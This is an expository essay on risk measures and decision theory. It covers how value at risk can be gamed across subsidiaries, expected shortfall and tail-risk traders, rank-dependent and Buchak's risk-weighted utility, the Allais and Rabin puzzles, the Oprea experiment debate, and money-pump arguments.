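A firm that owns both bonds can put each one in a separate subsidiary. Each subsidiary then reports a value at risk of 0, although the firm as a whole has the same bonds as before. Embrechts and colleagues worked out how far a group can take this when every member wants to minimise its own value at risk. If party i ignores the worst share αᵢ of its cases (5% for a 95% value at risk), the lowest total that the parties can report is

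minimum of VaR_α₁(X₁) + … + VaR_αₙ(Xₙ) = VaR_(α₁+…+αₙ)(X),

where X is the total loss and X₁ to Xₙ are the parts they divide it into. The ignored shares add up. Two parties at the 95% level can report as little as the 90% value at risk of the total, and ten can report as little as its median.

If a firm's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, its 95% value at risk is 95. The firm can lower the reported total to 50 by dividing the possible losses among ten subsidiaries. The first takes the whole loss if it is above 95, the second takes it if it is between 90 and 95, and so on down to the ninth, which takes it if it is between 55 and 60. Each of these nine has a 5% chance of losing anything and reports a value at risk of 0. The tenth takes all losses up to 55 and reports 50.

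Twenty parties can divide a loss that is certain to occur so that each reports a value at risk of 0. Suppose the loss is 100, and they agree that each of twenty equally likely states will assign all of it to a different party. Each party then has a 95% chance of losing nothing, so each reports a value at risk of 0. If they had split the loss equally, each would have reported 5.

The twenty parties can even report a profit by adding side bets. If the party that pays also gives 1,000 to each of the other nineteen, everyone has a 95% chance of gaining 1,000 and reports a value at risk of −1,000, but one of them will lose 19,100. The side bets can be as large as the parties like, so the reported total has no lower bound. Embrechts and colleagues show that this is possible whenever the ignored shares add up to more than 100%, and it can also happen at exactly 100%, as in this example.

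Wang and Wei (2020) point out that mutually exclusive losses are important in these arrangements. In classic risk sharing among risk-averse parties, by contrast, everyone's loss rises when the total rises, so all the parties have a reason to keep the total down. Under the twenty-state arrangement, each party ignores the one state in which it has to pay. A market among such parties puts no price on the risk they ignore. The two subsidiaries with one bond each together ignore 10% of cases, and the chance of any default is only 7.84%, so neither would pay anything for insurance in the equilibrium that Embrechts and colleagues construct.

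These arrangements are also fragile. If one of the twenty states turns out to have a 5.1% chance, the party that pays in that state has a value at risk of 100 instead of 0, or 19,100 instead of −1,000 with the side bets. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no optimal division is robust to small errors in the model if any party uses value at risk. Embrechts, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs*, found that parties that disagree about probabilities have a competitive equilibrium if they use expected shortfall but not if they use value at risk. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) extends the problem of the firm and its subsidiaries to parties that judge a loss by its worst-case quantile.

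### Meeting a limit by enlarging the worst losses

Basak and Shapiro studied value at risk as a limit on an investor who maximises expected utility and is risk-averse at every level of wealth. The investor must keep final wealth at or above a floor with a probability of, say, 95%. The best plan is to let wealth vary with the market in good outcomes, insure against intermediate ones so that wealth ends exactly at the floor, and leave the worst 5% uninsured.

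Like Föllmer and Leukert's option seller, the investor leaves the worst outcomes uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. Which outcomes it leaves uninsured depends only on the market and the limit, not on the investor's preferences or starting wealth. Insuring the intermediate outcomes costs money, so the investor has less left for all the others, including the worst.

The Kelly investor, who maximises expected log wealth, shows the size of the effect. Suppose they start with 100 in the market used earlier, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and one year to go, and measure their final wealth relative to the safe asset. They end below 56.1 in 5% of cases, so their 95% value at risk is 43.9. If a rule limits their value at risk to 20, they insure about a fifth of all outcomes at a floor of 80 and pay for this by giving up about 3.5% of their wealth in every uninsured outcome. The worst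 5% of cases remain uninsured, so every loss there is larger and final wealth is now below 54.1, even though the limit has cut value at risk by more than half.

Basak and Shapiro consider this a serious problem because regulators hope the limit will prevent the large losses that cause insolvencies. They suggest it might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, if those institutions were managing value at risk, as press reports indicated. Their model also predicts that investors under such limits make the stock market more volatile when it is falling and less volatile when it is rising. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, builds on their model and finds that these investors tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intend.

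### Expected shortfall

The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, those cases consist of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For two bonds from different issuers, both default in 0.16% of cases, and the other 4.84% in the tail are single defaults. The average is

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2,

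which is well below the sum of 160 for the separate bonds. The table gives both measures for the examples so far.

| Position | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two bonds, same issuer | 0 | 160 |
| Two bonds, different issuers | 100 | 103.2 |
| One of twenty parties, equal split | 5 | 5 |
| One of twenty parties, pays all in one state | 0 | 100 |
| Kelly investor, no limit | 43.9 | 52.0 |
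| Kelly investor, value at risk limited to 20 | 20 | 53.7 |

Expected shortfall is lower for the diversified pair of bonds than for the concentrated one. It also removes the advantage of dividing up the certain loss, because the twenty parties report a total of 100 if they split it equally and 2,000 if one of them pays everything. It rises slightly when the Kelly investor meets its value-at-risk limit. Expected shortfall is coherent because it is subadditive in general and satisfies the other three axioms.

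Expected shortfall also responds gradually to small changes in probability. If a bond's default chance rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, its value at risk jumps from 0 to 100, while its expected shortfall rises from 98 to 100.

Expected shortfall at the 95% level can also be calculated as the highest expected loss under any probabilities that are at most twenty times the original ones. For the single bond, this means raising the chance of default from 4% to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be constructed in a similar way, as the highest expected loss over some set of probabilities.

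A practical objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to check against experience than value at risk. Over 250 trading days, a bank can count how often its loss exceeded the reported 95% value at risk and compare that with the expected 12 or 13. To check expected shortfall, it has to judge whether the average loss on those few days was about right, and one extreme day can change that average a lot. Armstrong and Brigo describe a continuing debate about this. One difficulty is that a quantile minimises a simple expected penalty, as explained earlier, while expected shortfall has to be scored together with value at risk.

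Basak and Shapiro proposed a related remedy, limiting expected losses instead of value at risk. A risk-averse investor under their limit loses less in bad outcomes than one with no limit. With reasonable parameters, expected losses under a value-at-risk limit can be several times as large as under theirs.

### Traders who seek tail risk

Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes large losses and takes them only to pay for insurance against other losses. Armstrong and Brigo consider traders who mind large losses much less. Such a trader has an S-shaped utility function, concave for gains and convex for losses, so each further unit of loss matters less than the one before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed this pattern in people's choices. Armstrong and Brigo add that such preferences can be rational for someone with limited liability, since a trader who brings down a bank loses only a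 job and perhaps a reputation.

Suppose a loss of x lowers a trader's utility by √x. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 then lowers expected utility by 0.01 × 100 = 1, while a 0.01% chance of losing a million lowers it by only 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, so the trader prefers the second risk. If no other losses are possible, both risks have an expected shortfall of 2,000 at the 95% level, so a limit on expected shortfall restricts them equally.

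Market prices can make it profitable to risk such losses. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and buyers will pay 30 for insurance that pays 1,000 when it does, a trader who sells one policy gains 30 in 99.9% of cases and loses 970 otherwise. The worst 5% of cases include the disaster (0.1%) and cases in which the trader gains 30 (4.9%). The average over this 5% is a gain of 10, so the expected shortfall is −10.

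Selling 1,000 of these policies gives an expected shortfall of −10,000 and a possible loss of 970,000. Each extra policy lowers the reported risk, so no limit on expected shortfall can stop the trader from selling more. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) traces the problem to positive homogeneity, one of the four axioms of coherence, which implies that if one unit of a position has no reported risk, neither do a million units.

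They also worked out when such a trade exists. In a complete market, where traders can buy and sell any payoff at a fixed price, the 95% expected shortfall fails as a limit exactly when insurance against some outcomes costs at least twenty times their probability (ignoring interest). This is the same factor as in the calculation with altered probabilities. A value-at-risk limit is much easier to evade, because the trader can sell insurance against any disaster with a chance below 5%, at any price above zero, and report a negative value at risk.

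In the Black-Scholes model, the price of insurance against an outcome has no upper bound relative to that outcome's probability, so Armstrong and Brigo conclude that no limit on expected shortfall constrains a tail-risk-seeking trader. The theorem is correct, but it relies on the trader promising sums that no buyer could expect to collect, in extremely unlikely outcomes. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over one year, the price exceeds twenty times the probability only in outcomes with a combined chance of less than one in 100 trillion.

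The evidence from more realistic markets is mixed. If traders can hold only assets with normally distributed returns, a 99% expected shortfall limit fails only if the Sharpe ratio is above 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo call unrealistic over a year or less. For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, they found that the result depended heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible models with frequent extreme returns, traders could evade the limit even when it covered only a very small share of the worst cases. This is worrying for a regulator because the data are least informative about the rare events on which the choice of model depends.

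All these results assume that the trader can trade unlimited amounts without moving the price and that the limit applies only once, to the final value of the portfolio. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) argues that the situation is very different if the limit applies throughout the trading period. A bank that recalculates its risk every day may notice that a disaster is becoming more likely and stop the trader from adding to the position, although closing it may be expensive by then.

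Armstrong and Brigo's remedy is to limit risk using expected utility, with a second utility function that represents the risk manager's view of losses. This function has to be concave, so that losses count for more as they grow. For example, the manager might require the average squared loss to stay below 100,000. One insurance policy from the example contributes 0.001 × 970² ≈ 941, and ten contribute about 94,090, but eleven exceed the limit, so the trader has to stop at ten. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in markets with a finite number of tradable assets, limits of this kind fail only if someone can make a profit with no risk.

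### Averaging the best cases

The upper-tail mean is the average over a chosen top percentage of outcomes. Like the tail average for losses, it reflects the size of outcomes beyond the cut-off, but it still excludes everything below the cut-off.

The earlier gamble offers a 26% chance of 101 and a 74% chance of losing a million. An agent that maximises the mean of the best quarter of outcomes prefers this gamble to a sure 100, because that quarter consists entirely of gains of 101. If the chance of winning falls to 24%, the best quarter includes one percentage point of losses, so its mean drops to −39,903 and the agent refuses. This upper-tail mean falls gradually as the chance of winning declines, instead of jumping suddenly as the quantile does, but the agent is still indifferent to the size of any loss outside the best quarter.

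Unlike the median, a tail average can also be dominated by a tiny chance of an enormous reward. When a gamble pays a prize with a chance below 25% and nothing otherwise, its upper-tail mean, the average over the best quarter of outcomes, is four times its expected value. In the earlier version of Pascal's mugging, an agent that maximises this mean pays once the stranger promises more than 1.25 trillion, a quarter of what an expected-value maximiser requires.

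An agent that minimises expected shortfall at the 5% level instead ignores everything outside the worst 5% of outcomes. Offered a sure 100 or a gamble with a 95% chance of a million and a 5% chance of 99, it takes the 100, because the worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes average 99. Both tail means are simple ways to weight outcomes by rank, giving equal weight to every case in the chosen tail and none to the rest.

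## Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

Rank-dependent rules can be more gradual than tail averages, giving every case some weight but worse cases more than better ones, or the reverse. The best-known argument for such a rule rests on a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais paradox

Suppose someone can choose between L₁ and L₂ and, separately, between L₃ and L₄:

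- **L₁:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- **L₂:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **L₃:** an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **L₄:** $1 million for certain.

Most people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. With L₁ or L₂ they will probably get nothing, so a much larger prize seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower. L₄ guarantees a million, and they don't want to risk getting nothing by choosing L₃.

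No utility function can produce both preferences. Preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

Preferring L₄ to L₃ requires u(1M) > 0.89u(1M) + 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(1M) gives

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0),

which is the opposite inequality.

We can also describe the lotteries as acts whose results depend on which of 100 tickets someone draws:

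| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0 | 5M | 0 |
| L₂ | 1M | 1M | 0 |
| L₃ | 0 | 5M | 1M |
| L₄ | 1M | 1M | 1M |

Tickets 12–100 pay the same under L₁ as under L₂, and the same under L₃ as under L₄. By the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that this description omits the regret of getting nothing after turning down a certain million, which makes the 0 in L₃ a worse outcome than the 0 in L₁. If the two have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this reply. One is that the theory may rule out almost nothing if any difference in circumstances can make a different outcome. The other is that the agent would need preferences about impossible options, such as a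 lottery that pays "nothing, with regret at refusing a certain million" when nobody had offered a certain million.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) concerns ordinary caution about small bets, rather than the very large sums in the Allais choices. He proved that if an expected-utility maximiser has a concave utility function, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. For example, someone who would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down one between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, however large.

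A short calculation shows why. Refusing the small flip at every level of wealth means that the next $110 always adds less utility than the last $100 did. Because the utility function is concave, the last $100 added at most 100/110 as much as the last $110. Each further $110 therefore adds less than 10/11 as much utility as the $110 before it. If the next $110 adds D, all possible gains together add less than

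D × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11D.

In the other direction, each $110 lost costs more than 1.1 times as much as the $110 above it. Losing $880 therefore costs more than

D × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) ≈ 12.6D.

No prize can make up for an even chance of losing $880, let alone $1,000.

The argument also works if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, which Buchak repeats, someone refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With wealth of $340,000, they must then refuse a coin flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670.

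### Weighting probabilities without violating dominance

One way to allow for such preferences is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p), so that a lottery is worth w(p₁)u(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ). Early rules of this kind could favor an option over one that never pays less and sometimes pays more. Suppose w(p) = p² and utility equals money. An even chance of 100 or 101 is then worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, so the agent prefers a sure 100. With w(p) = √p, an even chance of 99 or 100 is worth 140.7, so the agent prefers it to a sure 100.

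The flaw in applying a weighting function w to each outcome's probability separately is that splitting one outcome into two nearly equal ones changes its total weight. With w(p) = p², a certain outcome has a weight of 1, but two outcomes with a 50% chance each have a combined weight of 0.5. The only increasing w that avoids this for every split and gives certainty a weight of 1 is w(p) = p, which gives expected utility.

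Rank-dependent rules avoid the problem by weighting the chance of getting at least a certain amount. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each further gain in utility multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting at least that much. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the value of the lottery is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The risk function r never decreases as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

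With r(p) = p², the even chance of 100 or 101 is worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25, slightly more than a sure 100. Moving probability to a better outcome can only raise the chances Pᵢ, so it never lowers the lottery's value. If r is strictly increasing, such a move always raises the value, so the agent fully respects dominance.

In Buchak's example, a gamble pays 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and 4 with probability ¼. If utility equals money, its value is 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) × 2, which is 2 with r(p) = p and 1.375 with r(p) = p². With r(p) = p², the three outcomes have weights of 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The outcomes 2 and 4 are equally likely, but 2 has three times the weight because it ranks lower.

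### Both puzzles under r(p) = p²

If u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2, the function r(p) = p² produces both of the common Allais choices:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |
| L₂ | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L₃ | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| L₄ | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses L₁ and L₃. The other agent chooses L₁ and L₄, because an extra percentage point of probability is worth more to it when the outcome is already likely. Raising the chance of a million from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199. In Buchak's phrase, risk-averse agents prefer to "get to certainty".

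The choices also depend on the utilities. With r(p) = p², they follow as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. If it is worth three times as much, the agent takes L₃. Buchak writes that the Allais choices fit the theory only if r is convex, but the inequality she derives requires only that r rise more from 0.99 to 1 than from 0.10 to 0.11. Many functions that are not convex throughout meet this condition.

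Rank-dependence also gives a simple answer to Rabin's puzzle. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money gives the better side of a coin flip a weight of ¼. It therefore values a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at −$47.50 and refuses the bet. It still accepts a coin flip that risks $1,000 if the prize is above $3,000.

That answer works less well once we include the agent's other risks. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Suppose the same agent's other wealth is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. If the agent judges the small flip together with that wealth, the flip adds about $4.90 to the total value, almost its full expected gain of $5, so the agent accepts. The other uncertainty is so large that the flip hardly changes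 which cases are worst. To explain why people refuse such bets, we would have to assume that they consider each bet separately.

A cautious agent with r(p) = p² values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws. If one draw has a chance p of reaching some level, then p² is the chance that both do. Similarly, an optimistic agent with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² uses the expected utility of the better draw, since this is the chance that at least one of the two reaches the level. If utility equals money, the cautious agent values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25 and the optimistic one values it at 75.

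An agent with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³ values a bet at the expected value of the best of three independent draws. It values a 26% chance of 100 at 59.5, so it prefers this bet to a sure 50. The expected-value maximiser described earlier made the same choice, but it could try the bet three times and keep the best result. This agent gets only one try and knows that its chance of winning is 26%.

### Quantiles and tail averages as special cases

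Most of the rules discussed so far fit the same formula with different risk functions. The last column gives each rule's value for a 26% chance of 100, assuming utility equals money.

| Rule | r(p) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p | 26 |
| Worse of two draws | p² | 6.8 |
| Better of two draws | 1 − (1 − p)² | 45.2 |
| Median | 0 up to p = 0.5, then 1 | 0 |
| 0.75-quantile | 0 up to p = 0.25, then 1 | 100 |
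| Mean of the three quartiles | rises by ⅓ just above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 33.3 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0 up to p = 0.75, then 4p − 3 | 0 |
| Mean of the best quarter | 4p up to p = 0.25, then 1 | 100 |

For a quantile, r jumps from 0 to 1 just above p = 1 − τ. Every gain that the agent has more than a 1 − τ chance of reaching counts in full, and every other gain counts for nothing, so the sum equals the utility of the τ-quantile. Maximax is the case where r jumps as soon as p exceeds 0, and maximin is the case where r stays at 0 until p reaches 1.

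For the mean of the best share β of cases, r(p) = p/β up to β and 1 after that. For the mean of the worst share α, r(p) is 0 up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. The bond that loses 100 with a 4% chance can be used to check the second formula. Its worst outcome is −100, and it has a 96% chance of doing 100 better. With α = 0.05, r(0.96) = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the bond's value is −100 + 0.2 × 100 = −80, which matches the expected shortfall of 80 found earlier.

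The slope of r is the weight the agent gives each part of the distribution, relative to its probability. In the expected shortfall example, the slope is 20 over the worst 5% of cases, so those cases count for twenty times their probability, and it is 0 everywhere else. Wherever r is flat, the agent is indifferent to changes in the outcomes at those ranks that leave their order unchanged, so quantiles and tail averages satisfy dominance only in its weak form. Because a quantile's risk function jumps, one percentage point of probability can reverse the agent's choice.

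### From Quiggin to Buchak

John Quiggin published the first rank-dependent theory, anticipated utility, in 1982. It weights cumulative probabilities and takes the probabilities as given. Quiggin intended it mainly to describe how people choose.

Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 keeps the weighting but makes utility proportional to money. His rule is therefore linear in money and can be curved in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility. The examples above with utility equal to money are all cases of it. The theory isolates the effect of r, but it can't describe someone who has less use for a second million than for the first.

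In 1989, David Schmeidler extended the approach to choices where the agent may have no definite probabilities. His Choquet expected utility replaces r(Pᵢ) with v(Eᵢ), a weight the agent gives directly to the event of getting xᵢ or better. These weights need not add up like probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

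The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives weights that fit the common choices in the Ellsberg paradox. Red gets 1/3, black and yellow get 1/9 each, "red or yellow" gets 4/9 and "black or yellow" gets 2/3. These weights make the bet on red worth more than the bet on black, and the bet on "black or yellow" worth more than the bet on "red or yellow". Economists have used Choquet expected utility both to describe such choices and to defend them as reasonable.

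In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman revised their earlier prospect theory to use cumulative probability weights. Cumulative prospect theory describes how people choose without recommending that they choose that way. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, such as the person's current wealth. It uses separate weights for gains and losses, and losses matter more than equal gains.

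Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which she set out at length in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), uses Quiggin's formula with the agent's own probabilities. Unlike Schmeidler's agent, hers has a probability for every event. A separate function r determines how much weight the agent gives each probability. The larger change is in the theory's purpose, since Buchak claims that a rational agent may choose this way.

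### What an agent's choices reveal

Like other rank-dependent rules, REU satisfies the sure-thing principle only for comonotonic acts, which are acts that rank the states alike. One of Buchak's examples uses a fair coin. The amounts below are the payoffs for heads and tails, and the values assume that utility equals money and r(½) = ⅓.

| First option (heads, tails) | Second option (heads, tails) | Values |
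|---|---|---|
| 10, 150 | 0, 170 | 56.7 / 56.7 |
| 110, 150 | 100, 170 | 123.3 / 123.3 |
| 10, 50 | 0, 70 | 23.3 / 23.3 |
| 110, 50 | 100, 70 | 70 / 80 |

In each row, the first option pays 10 more than the second on heads and 20 less on tails. The agent is indifferent in the first three rows, where heads is the worse result and the extra 10 makes up for the 20 lost on tails. In the last row heads is the better result, so the same trade takes 20 from the worse result to add 10 to the better one, and the agent refuses it. Expected utility theory requires indifference in the last row too, because the first three rows imply that going from 100 to 110 is worth exactly as much as going from 0 to 10.

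Buchak compares risk weighting to distributing money among people. We might accept taking 20 from the richest person to give 10 to the poorest, but not taking 20 from the poorest to give 10 to the richest.

The restricted principle allows the Allais choices because the four lotteries do not all rank the tickets in the same order. Ticket 1 pays more than tickets 12–100 under L₂ but less under L₃. If tickets 12–100 paid $5 million in one pair and $10 million in the other, they would be among the best tickets under every option, and the principle would require the agent to have the same preference in both pairs.

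Buchak's representation theorem gives conditions on preferences under which an agent maximises REU. When they hold, the agent's choices uniquely determine its probabilities and risk function, and determine its utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. The choices therefore distinguish the two reasons for refusing a gamble in the earlier coffee example. An agent with u(x) = √x and r(p) = p and an agent with u(x) = x and r(p) = p² assign the same value to any bet that pays either a prize or nothing. Both value a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25, for example. But if we add 100 to both outcomes, the first agent values the flip at 145.7 and the second values it at 125.

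The theorem also separates caution from pessimism. In the coin example, the agent gives the worse side a weight of ⅔, as if it believed that whichever side was worse would probably come up. One of Buchak's conditions, strong comparative probability, rules out such a belief. It requires that an agent that prefers to attach the better of two prizes to one event rather than another keep that preference whatever the prizes are and whatever it gets if neither event occurs. An agent that is always indifferent to which side of the coin carries the better prize must consider the two sides equally likely, so the extra weight on the worse side comes from r.

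### Buchak's case for choosing the weights

According to Buchak, an agent that knows how much it values each outcome, and how likely each outcome is under each act, must still decide how willing it is to give up the chance of a very good result for a better minimum. For example, it may have to choose between an act that guarantees something fairly good and one that may bring something much better or nothing at all.

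Two people can value money the same way and agree about all the odds, yet still choose differently, and Buchak thinks both can be rational. The risk function measures how an agent pursues what it wants when it can't be sure of getting all of it. It is neither a belief about the world nor a desire for some outcome. We don't require every rational agent to have the same utility function, and she sees no more reason to require the same risk function.

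An expected-utility theorist can accept that an agent needs some way of combining utilities and probabilities and still insist that averaging is the only correct one. Buchak accepts that there may be good arguments for averaging, but she puts the burden of proof on its defenders. Their main arguments concern planning, free information and long series of gambles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests thinking of r as the solution to a problem of fairness among the agent's possible future selves. A convex r gives more weight to the selves who end up worse off. The comparison helps explain why someone might want a convex r, but it is weaker as an argument for one. When people divide money among themselves, they all exist and some can complain that others got more, whereas only one of the possible selves will ever exist. A similar reason persuaded Samuelson to accept independence.

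Buchak's conditions on r are also so weak that they permit the step functions for maximin and maximax. If meeting these conditions is enough for rationality, some very extreme behaviour is rational.

### The evidence on probability weighting

Psychologists and economists usually estimate people's probability weights by asking what sure amount of money a lottery is worth to them. If someone values a 10% chance of $25 at $5, and we treat utility as equal to money, the 10% chance has a weight of 5/25 = 0.2. People typically give small chances of a gain more weight than their probability and large chances less. A graph of weight against probability is therefore shaped like an inverted S, above the diagonal at small probabilities and below it at large ones.

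This differs from r(p) = p², under which a 10% chance of $25 would be worth only 25 cents. An inverse-S function can still produce the Allais choices because it rises steeply near certainty. For example, those choices follow if r(0.10) = 0.20, r(0.11) = 0.21 and r(0.99) = 0.90, and $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million. But people with such weights also overvalue long shots, so they are not cautious in general.

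People typically show the reverse pattern for losses, seeking risk when a loss is likely and avoiding it when a loss is unlikely. Together with the results for gains, this is called the fourfold pattern.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern depends on risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, since it involves no risk.

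In the main sample of 184 people recruited online, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Participants who showed more of the classic patterns (the fourfold pattern and extra sensitivity to losses) with lotteries also tended to show more of them with mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them for lotteries but not for mirrors. With students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions, and 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to evaluate.

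Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) disputed this in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at their exact worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reported that about 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions, 12.4% still gave incoherent answers.

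Confused answers alone can create an inverse-S weighting curve. Suppose a fifth of participants pick a random amount between $0 and $25 and everyone else gives the exact expected value. The average answer is then $4.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and $20.50 for a 90% chance, which implies weights of 0.18 and 0.82. The median answer would still be correct in both cases.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to use means or medians. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that even participants who made no errors on the questions misvalued mirrors on average, in the direction that prospect theory predicts. He also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach the task, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. About 75% of the deviations from expected value were in the predicted direction, but that doesn't rule out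 random answers. Answers spread evenly between $0 and $25 would put 75% of the deviations in that direction for lotteries with a 25% or 75% chance of winning, and 90% for those with a 10% or 90% chance.

The correlation between the two versions has the same weakness, since careless participants would misvalue both. Wu (2025) reports in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that the revised comment attributes the correlation to such noise. Another experiment by Wu, described by Data Colada, avoids the problem by offering simple choices between two options, where random answers can't produce the pattern. With lotteries, participants took more risk for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but with mirrors they treated the two alike. This is better evidence that risk itself matters, although only half of the participants took the 10% lottery.

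Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but not what he infers from it. Wakker notes that Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception and considered the resulting departures from expected utility irrational. Finding the same mistakes in riskless tasks would then support their theory. In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea says he was not proposing to replace prospect theory with complexity.

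This makes people's typical weights poor evidence for Buchak's view, since some of them may come from confusion. It doesn't settle whether she is right, because she doesn't claim that those weights are rational. Someone who learns that they valued a certain $22.50 at $18 has a clear reason to change their answer, but someone who prefers a certain million to L₃ can understand the odds perfectly and still want the guarantee.

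## Is it irrational to weight outcomes by rank?

Most arguments that weighting outcomes by rank is irrational turn the Allais choices into a sequence of decisions. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, tests Buchak's theory on an agent called Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². Suppose, as before, that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. She has an 89% chance of getting a utility of 1 straight away. Otherwise, she chooses between a utility of 1 for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 2 and a 1/11 chance of 0.

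At the start, Rhoda can plan to take the sure 1, which gives her the Allais lottery L₄, worth 1, or plan to gamble, which gives her L₃, worth 0.9901. She therefore plans to take the sure 1. But if she reaches the choice, she prefers the gamble, which is then worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65.

At the start, the 1% chance of ending with nothing has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, while the 10% chance of getting 2 instead of 1 has a weight of 0.10² = 1%. By the time she reaches the choice, winning the gamble has a probability of 91% and a weight of 83%.

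### Planning and money pumps

Peter Hammond uses trees like this one to argue against such agents. He assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and that an agent should plan to do what it will later prefer to do. Suppose the 89% branch pays nothing instead of 1. Planning to take the sure 1 then amounts to L₂ and planning to gamble amounts to L₁, but Rhoda faces the same choice as before if that branch doesn't occur. If only what can still happen matters, she must choose the same way in both trees. If her plans must also match her choices, she can prefer L₁ to L₂ only if she prefers L₃ to L₄, as the sure-thing principle requires. Anyone with the Allais preferences therefore has to reject one of the assumptions.

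Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how someone could exploit the conflict. Suppose a dealer offers Rhoda 0.995 for sure in exchange for her place in the tree. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would gamble when she reached the choice, so she values the tree at 0.9901 and accepts. She ends up with 0.005 less than the sure 1 she could have had by refusing both the dealer and the gamble. If she is naive, she refuses the offer because she plans to take the sure 1, and then gambles anyway.

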